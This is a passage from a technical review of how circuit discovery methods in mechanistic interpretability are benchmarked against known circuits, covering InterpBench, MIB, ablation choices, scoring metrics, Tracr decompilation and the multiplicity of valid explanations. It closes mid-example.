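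Under zero ablation, however, half of the nodes outside the bracket model's circuit have an effect of at least 0.75. One likely reason is that strictness allows an outside component to add a constant to the residual stream. Swapping the component's activation between inputs or replacing it with its mean leaves that constant unchanged, but setting it to zero removes something that later layers may depend on. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The spam model supports the second point, because zeroing its circuit has no effect even though swapping the same activations always changes the output.

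Constants can't explain the last column, because mean ablation would preserve them. This column is the usual test of faithfulness, and the known circuit for the running fraction fails it completely. Gupta and colleagues explain that numerical tasks are sensitive to small errors and that replacing many activations at once can put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.25 increases accuracy to 84%, and raising it to 0.5 increases accuracy to 99%. But the correct answers all lie between 0 and 1, so a model that always output 0.5 would score 100% at a tolerance of 0.5.

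The 14 main models with a fixed set of answers did better, with accuracies between 63% and 100%. The original training never swapped several outside components together, so weakness under joint ablation isn't surprising. The labels for these 16 models are well supported as statements about single components, but it is less certain that the labelled components could do the task without the others.

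### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Gupta and colleagues generated 26 of the programs with GPT-4 and took the other 59 from TracrBench. They evaluated discovery methods on models based on 16 of the GPT-4 programs and added the other 69 Tracr-based models later.

The trained transformers have up to four heads in each layer, while the compiled originals usually have one or two, so some heads can lie outside the circuit. The team kept each step in the layer where Tracr put it but assigned it to a randomly chosen head in that layer. In a two-layer model that computes the running fraction with four heads per layer, the circuit would contain 2 of the 10 components (8 heads and 2 MLPs). Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card. The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of a naturally trained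 model than Tracr's are.

Many of the circuits are very small. About two thirds of the TracrBench tasks apply a fixed function to each number separately, such as taking its cosine or checking whether it is prime. A single MLP acting as a lookup table can do this without attention. In half of the 16 main models, the published effects under mean ablation are the same for every circuit node, which suggests that the circuit has only one node. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, which extends InterpBench with a description of what each component does. It has 163 labelled components in 84 circuits, or fewer than two per circuit. The collection therefore tests a method's ability to trace connections between components less than the number of models suggests.

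The remaining model performs indirect object identification, the task in the example about Ana and Luis. It has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a residual stream of width 64. Its circuit is the simplified one with three heads, which the researchers wrote by hand instead of compiling from RASP. This shows that SIIT doesn't depend on Tracr. They applied the IIT and strictness terms to the last token, where the missing name belongs, and trained the other tokens with ordinary cross-entropy.

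However, they aligned each step of this circuit with an entire layer. The reference therefore identifies the layer where S-inhibition takes place, but not which of that layer's four heads perform it. A method that returned one head from the correct layer might be exactly right or might have missed the other three.

### What counts as part of the circuit

Researchers also have to decide when a component counts as part of the circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) uses four Tracr programs and labels the query, key and value parts of each head separately. It counts a part as in the circuit if its output to the residual stream is not zero. This rule suits compiled models, where unused parts have weights of exactly zero, but it would be almost useless for a trained model, where practically every head writes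 something to the residual stream.

Even in a compiled model, a component can write a value that doesn't affect the output. InterpBench seems to contain an example. Its published effects for the task of copying the input fit a circuit of two nodes, where swapping one always changes the output and swapping the other never does. The reference circuit includes both because the compiled program had a component at each node. A discovery method that relied on swaps would have no basis for including the second node, but omitting it would count as a mistake.

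SIIT constrains whole heads and MLPs, so InterpBench has no ground truth for which part of a head matters. In the compiled running-fraction model, `is_x` enters the head only through the value. In a trained model, `is_x` might also affect where the head attends, and the head could still pass every test. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a head as found if a method reports any one of its query, key or value.

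Edges give a more detailed reference than nodes, because two components can both belong to the circuit without exchanging information. A researcher tests an edge by changing only what one component receives from another. InterpBench lists the edges in each circuit. Some discovery methods return only nodes, and for these Gupta and colleagues assume that an edge is in the circuit if both the nodes it connects are.

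This assumption can add edges that don't exist. In the toy transformer with three heads in successive layers, the duplicate-token head passes its result to the S-inhibition head, which passes its own result to the name-mover head. A method that found exactly these three heads would be credited with both edges, but also with a false one running directly from the duplicate-token head to the name-mover head. One of its three edges would be wrong even though all its nodes were correct.

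## Scoring circuit discovery against the known circuit

Most circuit discovery methods score each edge or node of a network by how much it seems to matter. If the true circuit is known, researchers can check whether its edges rank near the top. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested ten variants of such methods in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), which includes one transformer with a known circuit. On that model, the best variant ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it about 81% of the time.

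### From a ranking to a score

Researchers first choose the graph, which determines what counts as an edge, and the ablation, which determines what replaces an edge's normal value. They then run the discovery method to score every edge. The edges that score above a threshold form the proposed circuit. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of proposed circuits, from an empty graph to the full one, and the researchers compare each with the known circuit.

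Each comparison has four counts. TP and FP are the numbers of true and false edges in the proposal. FN is the number of true edges it misses, and TN is the number of false edges it correctly leaves out. The usual rates are

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Suppose a graph has 200 edges, 10 of them true, and a method returns 20 edges, 9 of them true. The true positive rate is 9/10 = 0.90 and the false positive rate is 11/190 = 0.058. Despite these good rates, precision is only 9/20 = 0.45, so most of the returned edges are wrong. This happens because the graph has 19 false edges for every true one. In a graph of 2,000 edges with the same 10 true ones, the same two rates would give about 115 false edges and a precision of 0.07.

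The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average. If the example's point is the only one known, joining it to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of (1 + 0.90 − 0.058)/2 = 0.92, so the AUROC can exceed 0.9 even when the circuit is mostly wrong.

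AUROC also doesn't require choosing a threshold, but O'Neill and Bui point out that someone using a method in practice has to pick one. On a model whose circuit is unknown, that person faces the same problem as a hardware analyst choosing a search depth.

### How the methods rank edges

In exact activation patching, the most direct approach, the researcher replaces what one component receives from another with the value from a different input, reruns the model and records how much the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every edge between components, so Mueller and colleagues could use it only on their smaller models.

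ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses real interventions. It works backwards from the output and removes an edge if ablating it changes the chosen measure by less than a threshold. Removed edges stay removed during later tests, so whether ACDC keeps an edge can depend on which edges it has already removed. Each run returns one circuit, and researchers get a ROC curve by running it at different thresholds.

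Subnetwork probing learns a mask instead. Each node has a number that determines how active it stays, and gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together. The loss rewards the masked model for behaving like the original and penalises it for keeping many nodes. Varying the strength of the penalty gives circuits of different sizes. An edgewise version learns a mask for each edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a fast approximation to activation patching. Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$. Let $a_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original input, $a'_u$ its output on the other input, $a_v$ the input of $v$, and $m$ the measure of the answer. EAP estimates the effect of the edge as

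$$\hat{E}_{uv} = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

The estimate for each edge is the change in the activation multiplied by the slope of the measure at the original input. A few runs of the model are enough to estimate every edge, however many there are.

The estimate can be wrong because it uses the slope at only one point. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with a single activation $a$ until $a$ reaches 1, then stays flat, and $a$ is 3 on the original input and 0 on the other. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers $m$ by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two values. At 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the slope is 1 twice and 0 four times. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct drop of 1.

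EAP-IG has two versions. One interpolates the activations in each layer. The other interpolates only the input embeddings and lets the model compute the rest, which takes fewer runs.

### Compiled models and perfect scores

The first comparisons used circuits that researchers had traced by hand in language models, along with a few Tracr models. Gupta and colleagues report that in 2023 Conmy and colleagues found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, including on the Tracr models.

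O'Neill and Bui proposed a method in 2024 that needs no ablations. It compares prompts that require the circuit with similar prompts that have no correct answer. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations with a few features from a larger set, converts each head's output on each prompt into a single code number. Heads rank highest if they produce many codes that appear only on the first kind of prompt. Training used only 10 examples, and the whole process usually took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small. On three hand-traced circuits, the method had a higher AUROC than ACDC, subnetwork probing and a third method, except that ACDC did better on the edges of one circuit.

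Hand-traced reference circuits are also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of each component in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task in the example about Ana and Luis. Swapping the activations of the first MLP changed the answer in 99.9% of cases, but the usual reference circuit doesn't include it. Some heads outside the circuit also had larger effects than some inside it. A method that found these components would score lower against the reference circuit, even though they affect the answer.

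Tracr models avoid this problem, but they make the test too easy. An idle head in a compiled model outputs zero on every input. Ablating it changes nothing, its activation never differs between inputs, and the sparse autoencoder gives it the same code on both kinds of prompt, so all the methods above would tend to rank it at the bottom. If every true component has even a small measurable effect, the AUROC is exactly 1. Idle components are also common, partly because Tracr often gives a model more layers than it needs, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes.

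A perfect score on Tracr programs would therefore be weak evidence for a method, because two methods that both reach 1 could still differ greatly on a model where every component does something. ACDC's results fit this account. Gupta and colleagues ran it on Tracr models and on trained models with the same circuits, and its edge AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr version in all but five cases.

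### Five methods on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the edges of InterpBench's 16 main models. They tested each pair of methods for a significant difference and calculated an effect size. When ACDC is compared with another method, the effect size is the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen task is higher than the other method's on a randomly chosen task, so 0.5 means no difference. They call values from 0.56 to 0.64 small and values above 0.71 large.

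| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beats EAP and the node version of subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that ACDC is substantially better than the edge version of subnetwork probing but indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Their claim about the edge version is too strong, because the effect size of 0.541 is below their own threshold for a small effect and lower than the value for EAP-IG.

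The two columns can disagree because the p-values appear to come from a paired test, which compares methods task by task. The smallest p-value in the full table, 0.000031, is 2/2¹⁶, the lowest such a test can give with 16 tasks. ACDC probably beat edgewise probing on most tasks, but by margins that were small compared with the differences between tasks. The comparison between EAP and edgewise probing also has the lowest possible p-value, which means EAP lost to edgewise probing on all 16 tasks.

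Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because they had trained the models to 100% on their tests. This may explain EAP's poor results, since EAP estimates the effect of a swap from the slope at one point, and a very small slope is a poor guide to that effect. EAP-IG avoids this problem by including points where the slope is larger. If the training did cause the small gradients, EAP's low rank may partly reflect how the test models were built.

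However, every method except EAP beat ACDC on a task that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. Gupta and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

InterpBench's models are tiny and each performs one task, while the models people want to understand have no known circuit. Mueller and colleagues included both kinds of model in MIB. They used InterpBench's method to train a new model with a known circuit for indirect object identification, and they report edge AUROC for it. They also used four language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, on the same task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

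Without a known circuit, they score faithfulness. Let $m$ be how strongly a model prefers the right answer to the answer that would be right for the counterfactual input, a changed version of the prompt. If $N$ is the full model, $C$ the proposed circuit and $\emptyset$ the model with everything ablated, then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)}$$

A circuit with $f = 1$ prefers the right answer exactly as much as the full model does. To avoid choosing one threshold, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ for circuits $C_k$ that keep a proportion $k$ of the edges, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%. They then estimate two areas:

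$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1-f(C_k)\right|dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, so higher is better. It has no fixed maximum, because a circuit that leaves out components that hurt performance can give the right answer a larger margin over the wrong one than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, faults included, so 0 is best.

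The table gives the results for the known circuit and for GPT-2 on indirect object identification. Unless otherwise noted, the methods used counterfactual ablation, which takes replacement values from the changed prompt.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
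| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Node attribution patching with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Information flow routes ranks edges without intervention, by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over edges. The comparison does not include ACDC.

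On the known circuit, the activation version of EAP-IG leads ordinary EAP by 0.08 when both use counterfactual ablation. The InterpBench results, for which Gupta and colleagues cite the same version, point in the same direction. EAP-IG's lead over EAP with mean ablation is only 0.03, which is a small gap on a single model. With 10 true edges in a large graph, for instance, the AUROC of a random ranking would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. Such noise probably explains why the random baseline, averaged over three rankings, scored 0.44 rather than 0.5.

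Exact activation patching scores 0.28, so true edges usually ranked below false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They add that the method tests each edge alone and can miss the effect of ablating several together. Neither point quite explains why the reversed ranking would score 0.72. One possible cause is the sign of the scores. An edge that strongly lowers the measure belongs in the circuit, but it would rank last if the scores were sorted from highest to lowest.

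Even a perfect method might not score 1 on this model. In InterpBench's own model for the task, the reference circuit assigns each step to a whole layer of four heads. If the MIB model has the same alignment, its reference circuit includes edges of heads that may do nothing.

A method gets a CMD of 0.75, the same as the random ranking, if its circuits recover nothing until they contain half the edges and everything only when they contain all of them. The first half of the range contributes 0.50 and the second contributes 0.25. Large circuits dominate the measure because it gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$. If one method needs 1% of the edges to match the full model exactly, another needs 5%, and smaller circuits recover nothing, their scores at the benchmark's ten sizes would be about 0.01 and 0.03. A gap of 0.02 near the top of the table can therefore mean that one method needs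 a circuit five times as large as the other's.

Mueller and colleagues rank the input version of EAP-IG first on average across all the language models and tasks, for both CMD and CPR, but it scored lower than ordinary EAP on the known circuit.

### The 2025 shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition built on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits:

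- Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry, Hybrid-Ens, averages the edge scores from three versions of EAP and from a mask-learning method that starts from EAP-IG's scores.
- Nikankin and colleagues improved the step from scores to a circuit. They recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose sign kept changing. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy choice of edges with an optimisation program.
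- Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

On GPT-2, Hybrid-Ens has the highest CPR at 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact activation patching and 1.85 for the input version of EAP-IG. The best submissions have a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. The gains are less consistent on other models. On the same task, the path method's CMD rises from 0.02 on GPT-2 to 0.57 on the small model Qwen-2.5. The entry from Nikankin and colleagues scores 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on simple multiple-choice questions, where ordinary EAP scores 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall and that the best one depends on the measure.

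Some of the published leads over the baselines are probably too large. Arad and colleagues say that all their scores come from MIB's private test set, but their baseline scores match MIB's main results rather than the private-set scores that Mueller and colleagues list separately. In those private-set scores, exact activation patching has a CPR of 2.39 and a CMD of 0.01 on GPT-2. Against these baselines, Hybrid-Ens leads by 0.04 on CPR instead of 0.13, and no submission beats exact patching on CMD.

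The competition shows that, in some settings, the submitted methods find circuits that behave more like the full model or perform better than it. None of these methods has a score on the known circuit, so the competition provides no evidence that they find more of the right edges.

### How the ablation changes the score

The choice of ablation affects both the ranking and the test used to evaluate it. In the MIB results for GPT-2, switching EAP from counterfactual to mean ablation worsens its CMD from 0.03 to 0.29. Optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with a fixed value chosen to do the least damage, gives a CMD of 0.30. But on the known circuit, where higher scores are better, counterfactual ablation does worst, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.78 for mean ablation and 0.77 for optimal ablation.

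Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to score higher on faithfulness because they also used it to evaluate the circuits. A method that ranks edges with the same intervention as the test has an advantage that may have little to do with finding the right circuit. AUROC removes this advantage, since the list of true edges stays the same whichever ablation the method used. A difference of 0.05 on one model doesn't show that mean ablation is better, but it shows that the large gap on GPT-2 doesn't necessarily reflect better recovery.

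The choice of counterfactual prompt also matters. Mueller and colleagues, citing Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), say that it largely defines the task. For example, the original prompt might be "After Ana and Luis had lunch, Luis gave the bill to". Replacing the second "Luis" with "Ana" changes which name is repeated but keeps the same two names. A head that only records which names occur would have nearly the same activation on both prompts, so swapping its activation would have little effect. If the counterfactual prompt used two new names instead, the same swap would bring in the wrong names. A method could reasonably include the head in one test and exclude it in the other, but both results are scored against the same reference circuit.

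Faithfulness tests can also be unreliable when they ablate many components at once. InterpBench's known circuit for computing the running fraction of "x" had 0% accuracy when mean ablation replaced everything else, so a search for circuits that are faithful under that ablation would reject the correct one.

### How nodes and edges change the score

For methods that return nodes, the score also depends on the rule for turning nodes into edges. Instead of requiring both ends of an edge, as Gupta and colleagues do, Mueller and colleagues count every edge that leaves a chosen node. The toy transformer with 15 nodes and 87 edges shows how much this matters. Its circuit has three heads in successive layers and two edges. Suppose a method finds exactly those three heads:

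| Unit of comparison | Returned | True | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Edges with both ends found | 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| All edges leaving a found node | 18 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The true positive rate is 1 in every row. The head in the first layer accounts for 11 of the 18 edges in the last row, because its output can reach every later component.

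This rule helps to explain why node methods do badly in MIB. MIB gives the same reason, that including one node adds many edges to the circuit's size. It ran node attribution patching on individual dimensions of each component's output, counting each dimension as a fraction of an edge, because even one whole component would have exceeded the smallest circuit sizes. The method still had a CMD of 0.38 on GPT-2, compared with 0.03 for EAP. This result shows that such circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits, but it doesn't show that the method chose the wrong components. Reporting node and edge scores separately could distinguish lower sparsity from a poor choice of components.

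### Recovering the source program

A circuit shows which components take part in a task, but not what each one computes. Recovering the RASP program that a transformer implements would be closer to recovering RTL from a netlist.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each with Tracr, and trained a larger transformer to translate the weights back into code. It takes in one weight matrix at a time, along with the matrix's position in the model. For each line of code, it outputs four symbols, which represent a function and up to three inputs.

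On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the outputs compiled, 73% did the same thing as the original program and 26% matched it exactly. Some of the inexact matches are still correct. In one case, the original and recovered programs differed only in that one took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with zero. A count cannot be negative, so the two programs were equivalent. Different programs can also compile to identical weights, and then no decompiler can determine which one the programmer wrote. Hardware researchers have the same problem when different RTL produces the same netlist.

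Both measures may overstate the decompiler's success. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the data set, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs. Random programs evidently often compute the same things, so a decompiler could sometimes be functionally correct without recovering the original steps. About 5% of the programs in the sample also had an exact duplicate. The training set was more than 50 times larger than the sample, so unless the researchers removed duplicates, it probably contained more than 5% of the test programs. Some of the exact matches may therefore be programs that were in the training set.

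The method is also far from practical use. The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it can decompile, and it has learned to handle only the sparse weights that Tracr produces. Even a correct result can take a person several minutes to understand.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues translated trained transformers into D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, using an exact translation instead of a learned one. D-RASP allows uneven attention, so it can express what a trained head does. The translation creates a variable for each path that information can take through the model. With four heads in each layer, there are 11 variables after the first layer, 56 after the second and 281 after the third. The full program reproduces the model's behaviour but is far too long to read.

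Huang and colleagues then simplify the program. Much as in circuit discovery, they use causal interventions to find parts they can remove without changing the predictions. They also replace learned matrices with simple operations, such as "attend to the same token", where these work as well. A trained model has no original program to compare with, so they compare the simplified program with the model itself. They call a program faithful if it makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every position where the model received training. This is a strict test, because a program with an independent 99.5% chance of agreeing at each position would match on only about 90% of inputs with 20 positions.

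The method often recovered short programs from small models that also worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on. One program found the most common token by counting how often each occurred. Others copied text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, or checked brackets by counting them. These programs match what earlier theory and interpretability work had suggested such models do, which gives them some independent support. But agreement with the model's predictions is a form of faithfulness and can't establish that the short program is the only correct description.

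Decompilation did not succeed on models that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms that don't resemble a program. But the translation may also have been inaccurate before the search for a short program began. It is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the input. Huang and colleagues found that this condition tends to hold for the models that handle longer inputs. Trained models with known RASP programs, such as most of those in InterpBench, could help to separate the two explanations if their architecture suits the method.

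## How the two kinds of ground truth differ

In both fields, the ground truth comes from a description written before the test, which is RTL for a netlist and usually a RASP program for a transformer. But researchers build the references differently and test recovery methods on different tasks, so similar scores in the two fields would not mean that the methods worked equally well.

| | Netlist from public RTL | Compiled transformer (Tracr) | Implanted circuit (SIIT) |
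|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A working design, written for use | A short program, usually written for testing | Mostly the same kind of program |
| Question for the method | Which group does each element belong to? | Which components do this one task? | Which components do this one task? |
| Disturbance | Synthesis optimises across boundaries | The compiler keeps operations apart | Training penalises effects from outside the circuit |
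| Source of the test object | The tools that make real netlists | A compiler that nobody uses for real models | Gradient descent with extra loss terms |
| Exactness | Exact function, approximate labels | Exact labels, nearly exact function | Labels and function that passed tests on sampled inputs |

### From the source to the test object

OpenTitan's developers wrote its RTL to make a working security chip, so the design includes awkward cases that a test author might not think of, such as its 31-bit program counter. Most InterpBench programs exist only as test cases. Writing programs for a test lets researchers control what it covers. To find out whether a method can follow a chain of six operations, an interpretability researcher can write a program that contains one, but a hardware researcher has to find a suitable design.

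A netlist method has to put every flip-flop in a group, so its errors are groups wrongly merged or split. A circuit discovery method leaves out most of the model, and its errors are components wrongly omitted or included. Gupta and colleagues note that each InterpBench model implements only one algorithm, so the components outside the circuit have no other function. They suggest building models that each implement many circuits. This would make the reference more like one for hardware, but circuits that shared components would raise the same problem as words that share flip-flops.

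A transformer's circuit also depends on the inputs, whereas a flip-flop belongs to the same register whatever data the chip receives. SIIT trains components outside the circuit so that their effect on the output doesn't vary across the task's inputs, but they may still affect the output on other inputs.

Synthesis can merge, duplicate or move logic, and its objective doesn't reward keeping the designer's multi-bit words intact. Tracr does much less of this. Lindner and colleagues say it combines consecutive elementwise operations into one and puts parallel MLP operations in a single layer, so two lines of a program can share an MLP. Otherwise, Tracr keeps variables separate. SIIT's strictness loss enforces separation between the circuit and the rest of the model.

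Hardware researchers make their test netlists with the same kinds of programs chip designers use. These netlists may be smaller, less optimised or freer of errors than real ones, but those are differences of degree. By contrast, nobody makes language models with Tracr. SIIT is closer to normal practice, but it still specifies what each component should do, whereas ordinary training does not.

A netlist should have exactly the same function as its RTL, and formal verification can often prove this for all inputs, but the netlist's labels are less reliable. In a compiled transformer, the labels are exact, but the function is sometimes only approximate.

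An implanted circuit is ground truth only to the extent that training and testing have established it. The 16 main InterpBench models scored perfectly on validation sets of about 4,000 to 24,000 inputs. If each input were an independent test, a perfect score on 4,000 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.075%, at 95% confidence. The effects of zero-ablating components outside the circuit are a bigger concern than this small possible error.

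### Many explanations of one small network

Even an exact reference may not be the only correct description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability. The paper uses an MLP trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network is small enough for every possible circuit to be listed.

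They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran each subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1 and checking that the labels agreed from layer to layer. In the second, they started with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, the swaps between inputs that IIT also uses, and kept it only if the network and the formula always responded the same way.

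The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, at least one for each.

An even smaller network shows how two interpretations can both fit. Let the inputs $A$ and $B$ be 0 or 1, and let ReLU be the function that sets negative numbers to zero:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-\tfrac12),\qquad y=3h_1-4h_2$$

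| $A+B$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The output is XOR. With a threshold of 0.5 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$, $h_1$ means "at least one input is 1" and $h_2$ means "both inputs are 1". With thresholds of 1.5 and 0.25, the meanings swap. In either case, the output is "at least one but not both", and the labels are correct for every input. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, two neurons have the same ambiguity, and half of the 24 valid interpretations use each labelling.

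Interchange interventions can distinguish the two interpretations in this example. Suppose the base is $A=1, B=0$ and the source is $A=B=1$. Taking $h_1$ from the source gives $y = 6 - 2 = 4$, which counts as 1 with an output threshold of 0.5. The first interpretation predicts 1, because "at least one" is still true and "both" is still false. The second predicts 0, because the swap makes "both" true. When $h_1$ is swapped, the first interpretation predicts the output correctly for all 16 pairs of base and source, and the second for only six.

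However, all 159 mappings in the larger network passed this kind of test, so swaps don't always leave one explanation.

The raw counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found twelve valid mappings, spread across four of the formulas. But the four formulas form two pairs, and the members of each pair differ only in negation, such as labelling a neuron "both" in one and "not both" in the other. Counting each pair once leaves two formulas and six mappings. Even the simpler formula, "at least one and not both", has more than one valid mapping, because either of two neurons can hold "at least one".

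As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training one network to compute several gates reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

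Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits, and each of these, joined to the complete earlier layers, gives a valid circuit for the whole network. They acknowledge that this network is still far from a language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

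### When a valid answer counts as an error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of two circuits for one task. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is "$A$ or $B$". If a researcher sets $B$ to zero, the output still equals $X$, so $A$ alone is a faithful circuit. $B$ alone is also faithful, as are both together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ alone and $B$ alone.

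Suppose a benchmark lists $A$ as the circuit and a method returns $B$. The method's precision and true positive rate are both zero, even though $B$ does the task perfectly. If the model also has eight idle components and the method ranks $B$ first and $A$ second, its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The score is slightly below 1 even though the method found the two components that matter.

More interventions can again distinguish the circuits. Setting $A$ to 1 makes the output 1 for any input, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts that the output still follows $X$. Only the circuit with both components predicts the effect of setting either one. Which circuit is correct therefore depends on whether the researcher wants a part that is sufficient for the task or an account of everything that can affect it.

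SIIT would change this network, because if $A$ were the intended circuit, swapping $B$ could change a 0 to a 1, and the strictness loss would penalise that. The reference for an implanted circuit is therefore probably closer to unique than the explanations in the XOR experiments, at least for whole heads and MLPs. But SIIT also removes a difficulty that methods face in other models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many model behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, which makes it hard to find a strictly necessary and sufficient circuit.

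Hardware evaluations also mark down valid alternatives, such as DANA's grouping of the DES cipher by rounds. But a chip's designer wrote one particular version, even when the netlist fits several. A naturally trained model has no designer's version, so there may be no fact about which of two circuits is the real one.

### Scoring what the parts do

One response is to test whether two circuits do the same thing, rather than whether they share the same components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing "D" after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". They drew tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. Running ACDC three times for each condition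 and model gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for different bands had different edges, and so did the circuits from repeated runs on the same band. But edges found with one band's tokens also helped with the others, and edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance in every model except the smallest. Comparing only the edges would have suggested that the models handled rare and common tokens differently.

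To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six models where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found both structural and functional differences. This makes the Pythia result more convincing, although the transfer test could miss accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

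Circuits that differ are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally equivalent. Someone who wants an alternative circuit counted as correct therefore has to test it, because citing redundancy is not enough.

The test also has to use exactly what the method returned. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra edges can make a poor circuit look as good as a complete one.

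Functional scores depend on the inputs as well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a network that adds and subtracts three hidden values:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+x$$

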